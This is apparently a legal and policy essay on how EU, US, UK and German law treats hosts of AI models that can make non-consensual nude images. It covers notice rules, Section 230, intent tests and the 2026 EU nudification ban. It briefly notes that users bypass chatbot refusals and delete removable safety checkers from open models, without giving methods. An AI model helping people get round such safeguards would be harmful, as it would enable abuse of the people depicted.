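Checking a complaint properly can also require expensive experts. In October 2020 the American recording industry's trade association demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, saying that it broke copy protection. GitHub took the program down, then restored it after receiving legal advice that it did not. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands, which it could afford because it belongs to Microsoft. Gorwa and Veale recount that when users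 asked Civitai's staff about legal risks in its early days, the staff replied that they had copied their terms of service and that "none of us are lawyers".

Strict duties could therefore favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and reviewers over millions of users. Smaller hosts might close, or buy their checks from companies such as Amazon, as Civitai did. Free tools like Hugging Face's classifier reduce this problem, at least for simple filtering. The classifier's page showed 28 downloads in a month, so few people seem to have noticed it so far.

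A host that moderates more also makes more political decisions. After Hugging Face removed models that sang in Xi Jinping's voice, it still hosted models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported. A co-founder had cited the company's rule against impersonation as one reason for the removal, and that rule applies equally to Biden. Hugging Face was banned in China at the time, so users had reason to suspect that the ban influenced the decision, whether or not it did.

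### The case for keeping models open

Hugging Face's 2023 newsletter makes the broadest case for openness, arguing that open development "decentralizes power so that many people can collectively work on AI" and that people from different backgrounds will notice harms that a single company would miss. But it also accepts "the responsibility that comes with potentially amplifying harm" and rejects an "all-or-nothing" view of releases, in which a model must be completely open or completely closed.

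There is good evidence that outsiders find problems. Casper and colleagues, who include a Hugging Face researcher and several prominent critics of AI companies, point out that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best then available. With a closed model, outsiders can study its answers but usually not its weights, and the developer can end their access. Gates create a milder version of the same problem, since an uploader may turn away a researcher who is likely to publish something embarrassing.

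Filters on hosted demos interfere with this much less. A researcher can still download the weights and read the code, including the filter's. Bouchaud and Semenzin could audit Spaces for filters only because the code was public. Outsiders can't examine Grok's filters that way and have to infer how they work from the pictures that get through.

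## What the law requires of hosts

Countries differ on whether anyone must install such a filter or remove a model. Depending on the law, a court or regulator enforcing such a duty may have to establish what the host knew or intended, what the tool is mainly for, or that reasonable safeguards were missing.

We can compare these tests using three hypothetical hosts. The first stores a general image model that can make clothed people in photos appear nude, though its developer never advertised this. The second lists an adapter advertised on its page for that purpose. The third runs the same adapter on its own computers for anyone with a browser.

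### What the host knew: the EU's notice rules

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material that users store with it as long as the host doesn't know about it. Once the host knows, it must remove the material or block access "expeditiously". When a victim claims damages, the host also loses its protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious.

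EU countries may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. But every host must give people an easy way to report illegal material. A host is treated as knowing about the material if a report is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that voluntarily searches for illegal material does not lose its protection from liability merely for searching. This only partly resolves the tension Keller described between screening and immunity, because the host must still act on whatever it finds.

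The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity such as selling a product. This is broad enough to include a file of model weights, because offering the file may be illegal even though nobody can see anything illegal in the numbers.

A report that people misuse the general model would probably not oblige its host to do anything, since the ability to draw a naked body is lawful. A report about the adapter is a much stronger basis for requiring action, because the adapter's purpose is stated on its page. The host that runs the adapter is in the weakest position, because Article 6's protection covers information that users provide, and it's doubtful that a picture generated on the host's own computers is the user's information.

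Ranking probably matters less in Europe than one might expect. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatic recommendations don't by themselves show that a platform knows about particular illegal videos. The court would presumably treat a list of trending models the same way, unless staff picked them.

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox (Lellouche, 2026, *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés*). Hugging Face is probably well below the threshold, since Huang puts its users at 18 million worldwide, though visitors without an account also count towards the threshold.

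The word "expeditiously" sets no fixed deadline. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament. They searched for all 720 members' names on 200 websites and found 50 members, including about one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" such material. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. "Associated with" is a broad term, and many of the other results were old search entries or pages that put a politician's name and portrait next to a link to an undressing tool.

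Their objection to the EU's rules doesn't depend on the exact count. A victim has to find the picture and report it, and by then the harm has happened. Most of the pictures are also on small sites, which are exempt from the heaviest duties. They want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have duties of their own, and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

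American law now sets a fixed removal deadline, but only for intimate photos and videos. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove one within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The removal duty began on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. If the commission counted each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 would risk about $5.3 million in penalties.

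Civitai looks like a covered platform because it hosts galleries of users' pictures. Hugging Face may be one too, since the definition includes services that mainly offer a forum for user-generated content. But the statute's examples of such content are messages, videos, images, games and audio files, and no court appears to have decided whether a library of models also counts.

Even on a covered platform, the Act doesn't seem to apply to models. It covers an "intimate visual depiction", and an adapter produces one only when somebody runs it. A woman who found an adapter of herself could have explicit sample pictures taken off its page within two days, while the adapter stayed up. If none of the samples were explicit, she would have nothing to request. The Act also does little about a hosted demo that shows each picture only to the visitor who asked for it, because the victim can't report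 a picture she has never seen.

Britain's rules have a similar gap. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain also requires removal within 48 hours. The regulator Ofcom has recommended that certain platforms detect illegal intimate images automatically by comparing their hashes with those of known images, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Hash matching helps when somebody posts the same picture again, but a model can produce a new picture with a new hash every time.

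### Section 230

An American victim who sued a host for damages would first have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and separately protects services that remove material in good faith. According to a 2022 article in Georgetown Law Technology Review, these protections let code and model hosts both carry and moderate their users' files.

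The host that only stores the general model has a strong defence, because the model's developer provided every number in the file. The host that lists the adapter can make the same argument even after receiving complaints, since courts have generally applied the immunity to services that knew about the material. American law differs sharply here from the DSA, under which a good complaint ends the host's protection.

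Ranking is riskier in the United States. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had shown her. Other appeals courts have given recommendations more protection, and it is unclear how any of these courts would treat a list of trending models.

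Running the adapter is the hardest case to defend under Section 230. The immunity doesn't cover anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. When a hosted demo makes a fake nude, the visitor supplies a photograph and a prompt, the uploader supplies the adapter, and the host's computers produce the picture. The host could argue that it only lent out a machine, much as a web host lends server space to a photo editor. A victim could answer that the explicit picture didn't exist until the host's computers made it. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that material an AI system generates might fall outside the immunity, but the Court didn't decide the question.

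Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal prosecutions and intellectual property law. The second exception may matter a great deal for adapters of real people. Many states let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether these state rights count as intellectual property under the exception. The appeals court for California and its neighbours held in 2007 that only federal intellectual property rights count. The appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in 2021, in a television presenter's suit over adverts that used her photograph. An actress's suit over an adapter of her likeness could therefore be dismissed at the start in one court and go ahead in the other.

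### What the host intended: from video recorders to Cox v. Sony

Even if Section 230 doesn't block a case, the victim must still show that the host did something unlawful. Most of the American rules on liability for facilitating someone else's wrongdoing come from copyright cases.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Selling a machine did not make the seller responsible for its customers' infringements if the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and many people recorded programmes simply to watch them later.

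*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that had both lawful and unlawful uses. The companies behind it had courted former users of Napster, which courts had forced to stop enabling piracy. They earned more from advertising as people shared more files, and had not tried to filter out pirated ones. The Court held that anyone who distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever else the tool can do. The missing filter helped prove that aim, but the Court added in a footnote that it would not have been enough alone.

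The most recent case is *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, a very large number of notices about subscribers who pirated music, and Cox had kept many of those subscribers online. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company isn't liable merely for offering the public a service that it knows some customers will use to infringe. The company must have intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

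The host of a general image model is safe under all three decisions. The host that lists the undressing adapter is very likely safe too, as long as the advertising is the uploader's, but not if the host writes the promotion or builds a feature mainly for undressing requests. Civitai's paid bounties would deserve a close look, though most of a bounty system can serve ordinary commissions. A service that runs the adapter is plainly tailored to abuse if its front page offers an "undress" button, but not if it runs any model a user chooses.

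These are copyright rules, and a woman whose face appears in a fake nude has usually suffered a different kind of wrong. She may own the copyright in the selfie used to make it, but copyright is an odd way to protect her. The closest guide outside copyright is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided terrorism because they recommended the group's posts and knew it used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and knowing in general that it used their services didn't amount to knowingly giving substantial help with the attack.

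A host could use *Taamneh* to argue that knowing some users will abuse women is not enough to make it liable. That argument would be weaker if the host had received a complaint about an adapter that depicts a particular woman and kept running it, because its help would be much more directly connected to the abuse. Under state negligence law, foreseeable harm can also matter more than intent. Kamachee and colleagues' conclusion that hosts which don't moderate models built for abuse "foreseeably amplify" the harm would be most useful to a plaintiff in a negligence case. So far, no court seems to have ruled against a model host on this ground.

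The law is therefore more lenient here than ordinary moral judgment. A shopkeeper who sells bolt cutters to a man who has announced a burglary does wrong because he knows what the man plans to do. Under *Cox*, knowing what some customers will do isn't enough to make a company liable, at least when it offers the same service to everyone on the same terms.

### What the tool is mainly for

Legislators have sometimes banned a tool itself instead of considering the person who supplies it. They then have to define the tool narrowly enough that the ban doesn't cover similar legitimate tools. Laws on hacking software were an early attempt to do this.

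Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply any "article", including a program or data, intending it to be used for hacking or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. Model weights are data, so the offence could in principle apply to an AI model. A host that stores a general model has no such belief about it. But suppose somebody sends the host a page on which someone boasts that a model has produced working ransomware, like the page Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face. If an employee reads it, concludes that criminals will probably use the model, and leaves it up, a charge based on that belief is at least arguable. Prosecutors have guidance on tools with legitimate uses, which makes a case over something like Metasploit unlikely, but that guidance is easier to change than the statute.

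Germany's section 202c, added to the criminal code in 2007, makes it a crime to prepare certain hacking offences by making or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. German security researchers feared that this would make their work criminal, and three people, including a university lecturer and the head of a security company, challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court dismissed their complaints because the law, read properly, didn't put them at risk of prosecution. A program that could be used for these crimes is covered only if someone developed or altered it with the intention of committing them, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in how its maker sells it.

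The German reading is close to the rule GitHub adopted in 2021. Under it, Nguyen Jang's Exchange exploit would almost certainly have been lawful, since he published it as a warning. An unlocked language model is harder to classify. Altering it to answer more questions doesn't establish that the uploader had a criminal purpose, but a page that advertises ransomware might.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, applies a purpose test to likenesses. It was passed mainly to protect musicians from imitations of their voices. Among other things, it lets people sue anyone who makes available a tool "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This test fits an adapter of a real person well, because the adapter has hardly any other function. It also avoids a weakness of Civitai's rule in early 2025, which depended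 on whether the sample pictures were decent. The test does not fit a general image model, which mostly produces pictures of people who don't exist.

The words "makes available" could cover a host as well as an uploader. Whether they do in practice will probably depend on Section 230 and the disagreement between appeals courts about state intellectual property. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee has not settled that question.

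British legislators have gone furthest with tools for making child abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering an image generator "made or adapted" for that purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. The wording would cover an adapter trained on abuse images but not the general model it modifies. Stan reported in July that the government planned a separate ban, by the end of 2026, on tools that undress adults in images.

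The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, has a narrow ban of this kind for facial recognition. Since February 2025, companies may not sell or use AI systems that build or expand face databases through *untargeted scraping*, which means collecting faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras. BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* lists this ban alongside those on social scoring and on live police identification of people in public. The scraping ban is aimed at companies that work like Clearview. It doesn't cover a library such as DeepFace, which compares faces but doesn't collect them, or a dataset of faces, which isn't an AI system. The ban would affect a host mainly if someone uploaded a finished scraper with instructions for building a searchable database.

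### Whether the safeguards were reasonable

An uploader can evade a purpose test by not stating the tool's purpose on its page. The EU's ban on undressing tools, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, addresses this by adding a test of safeguards. The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Before the ban, according to Euronews (2026), EU law treated undressing mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited it.

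The new text covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider may not put a system on the market if either of these is true:

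1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

People who use a system break the ban only if their purpose is to make such material. A designer who uses an unfiltered editor for furniture catalogues does not break it, and neither does someone who gets an explicit picture by accident.

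In the explanatory part of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council list several possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and taking complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or people report.

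The image editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested in the summer would have had trouble meeting this standard. Most complied with a plain request, so the outcome was foreseeable and seems to have taken no technical skill to reproduce. The big chatbots refuse such requests, which gives some idea of the state of the art, although Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that people can get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google. Hugging Face also offers a free, small classifier that flags such requests, so the maker of a demo can hardly claim that a filter was unavailable.

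The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that hide the intimate parts and show nothing sexually explicit. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok in January showed women in bikinis, and a tool that produced only such pictures would remain legal under this provision, however humiliating they were. The ban also exempts cartoons and physically impossible bodies, as well as medical uses and virtual changing rooms with the person's consent.

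A system intended for explicit pictures of real people, such as one for adult performers who have agreed, needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Hawkins and colleagues wanted hosts to require something similar of uploaders. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish internet freedom group, Alexandersson (2026) objects that a tool can hardly know whether someone has consented. The consent requirement answers this objection for specialized systems, and a general editor doesn't need to know because it can refuse to undress anyone. Alexandersson's worry about overblocking is more convincing. A company that faces an enormous fine for letting too much through, but none for blocking a painter's lawful request, will tend to block such requests.

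People who test whether a model produces child abuse material also get some protection. The regulation allows such tests where national law recognises a defence, but it doesn't create the defence, so a host that tests models in several countries needs to check each country's law.

### Open models and removable safeguards

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from these bans. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the exemption excludes anything that falls under Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, so an undressing tool is banned even under a free licence. The Act is otherwise fairly lenient towards people who share components. Under its introductory text, putting a component in an open repository doesn't in itself count as making money from it, and people who publish free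 tools are exempt from some of the paperwork that other suppliers owe to makers of high-risk systems.

It is less clear how the ban applies to a safety checker that users can delete from an open-weight model. The developer can rely on the checker if deleting it counts as a "significant technical modification". Otherwise, the checker would not count as a safeguard, and the developer would have to clean the training data or build refusals into the weights. The regulation mentions open-source releases only in relation to correcting misuse afterwards, where the reasonable steps depend on how the developer released the system.

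Köver's account points towards the more lenient reading. Someone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the altered system as a new product. AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers liable for every misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. That is a good reason not to blame developers for what a determined abuser does with their model. But deleting a checker takes a minute, and if doing so always shifted the blame away from developers, they would have little reason to prefer safeguards that are harder to remove.

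A private person who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph may not break the AI Act. The marked-up text keeps an older provision that exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity from the Act's obligations for users. Alexandersson nevertheless calls this a direct breach, and the Commission's announcement that such systems may not be "used in the EU" could give the same impression. The classmate would probably have to rely on national criminal law, which Alexandersson also expects to handle most such cases. This makes it more important who is responsible for supplying the tool.

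### Does a host count as a provider?

Under the AI Act, a *provider* is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Storing somebody else's file doesn't fit this definition. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which has further parts such as an interface, and the new ban is worded for systems. Applied to hosts, the definitions give roughly these results:

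| What the host does | Likely provider | What the host probably owes |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a general image model | The developer, if the weights count as a system at all | Removal under the DSA if a report shows illegality |
| Lists an adapter advertised for undressing | The uploader, if the adapter counts as a system | Removal once it knows |
| Runs an uploader's demo | The uploader | Removal or suspension once it knows, possibly more |
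| Runs an image generator under its own name | The host | Reasonable safeguards from the start |

The bottom row is the clearest case. If Civitai offers visitors in Europe an image generator under its own name, Civitai is very likely the provider, even if other people made the models it uses.

It is less clear whether the ban covers the adapter. Alexandersson writes that anyone who makes an adapter to undress people is the provider of a prohibited system, and that sharing it in the EU is illegal. But he also writes that it isn't obvious whether distributing weights is covered in the same way. An adapter needs a base model, which makes it look like a component rather than a complete system. But excluding it would let people avoid the ban by shipping the tool in two pieces, and a court might well refuse to accept that.

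It is also unclear whether the law covers hobbyists. In EU product law, putting something on the market normally means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and many people who upload a demo earn nothing from it. If they aren't acting commercially, there may be no provider to fine, even though the host may charge for the hardware and profit from the visitors. Regulators might then argue that the host itself supplies the system, since its computers turn the uploaded code into a working demo.

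Hosts have argued the other side of this for years, and their argument has some merit. A repository differs from an undressing service, and a rule that treated Hugging Face as the maker of a million applications would require it to inspect all of them before publication, which the DSA was meant to avoid. But Stan pointed out in July that a ban on apps would miss tools that don't need to be apps. A regulator could address both points by keeping the uploader as the provider and requiring the host to act quickly on any demo it knows can undress people. A 2025 European Commission guideline already points in this direction for providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a provider that learns of prohibited misuse, for example because the system runs on its own platform, should take appropriate measures.

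The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new ban the day the ban took effect, and people can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Until the Commission adopts a final version, and probably until a court rules, hosts will have to judge the cases in the middle rows of the table for themselves.

### Defective products

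Victims in Europe may soon have another route to compensation. EU countries must apply the new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a teenager diagnosed with a psychological illness after a fake nude of her circulated at school could in principle make a claim, even though she never used the product.

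She would have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. An unfiltered editor on a commercial website might fail that test. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which covers much of what people upload to model hosts. It also excludes plain information, and nobody has settled whether a file of weights is software or information. An online marketplace is liable only in limited circumstances, mainly if it lets customers believe it supplies the product itself. Companies that sell finished undressing tools therefore face much more legal risk under the directive than hosts do.

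### Who enforces the ban, and the French referral

Fines under the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky points out. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, regulators would probably calculate the percentage from the whole group's turnover, which would make the maximum fine much larger.

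National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks. According to Köver, it received more than 40 new posts for its work on the whole AI Act. The Commission takes over when an AI system is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X. Authorities can take a system off the European market, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

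On the first day, the European Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading. Its announcement mentions no such request to a model host. Most people find these apps through app stores and search engines, so it was sensible to start there. But the apps need models, which their developers can get from the same libraries as everyone else.

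After the French referral of AI Forensics' audit in July, the Commission said it was examining the findings on Hugging Face. It pointed to the DSA and to parts of the AI Act due to take effect on 2 August, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*. Neither the Commission nor the French authorities, Arcom and Pharos, appear to have announced a decision since.

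The July findings could not support a fine under the new ban, because the ban didn't apply then. An authority that wanted to use it would have to repeat the test. The findings may matter more under the DSA, because a report that names particular demos and shows what they produce is about as precise as a notice can be. Hugging Face has had this report since July, so if some of those demos still undress people in photos in December, the company will find it hard to argue that it didn't know.
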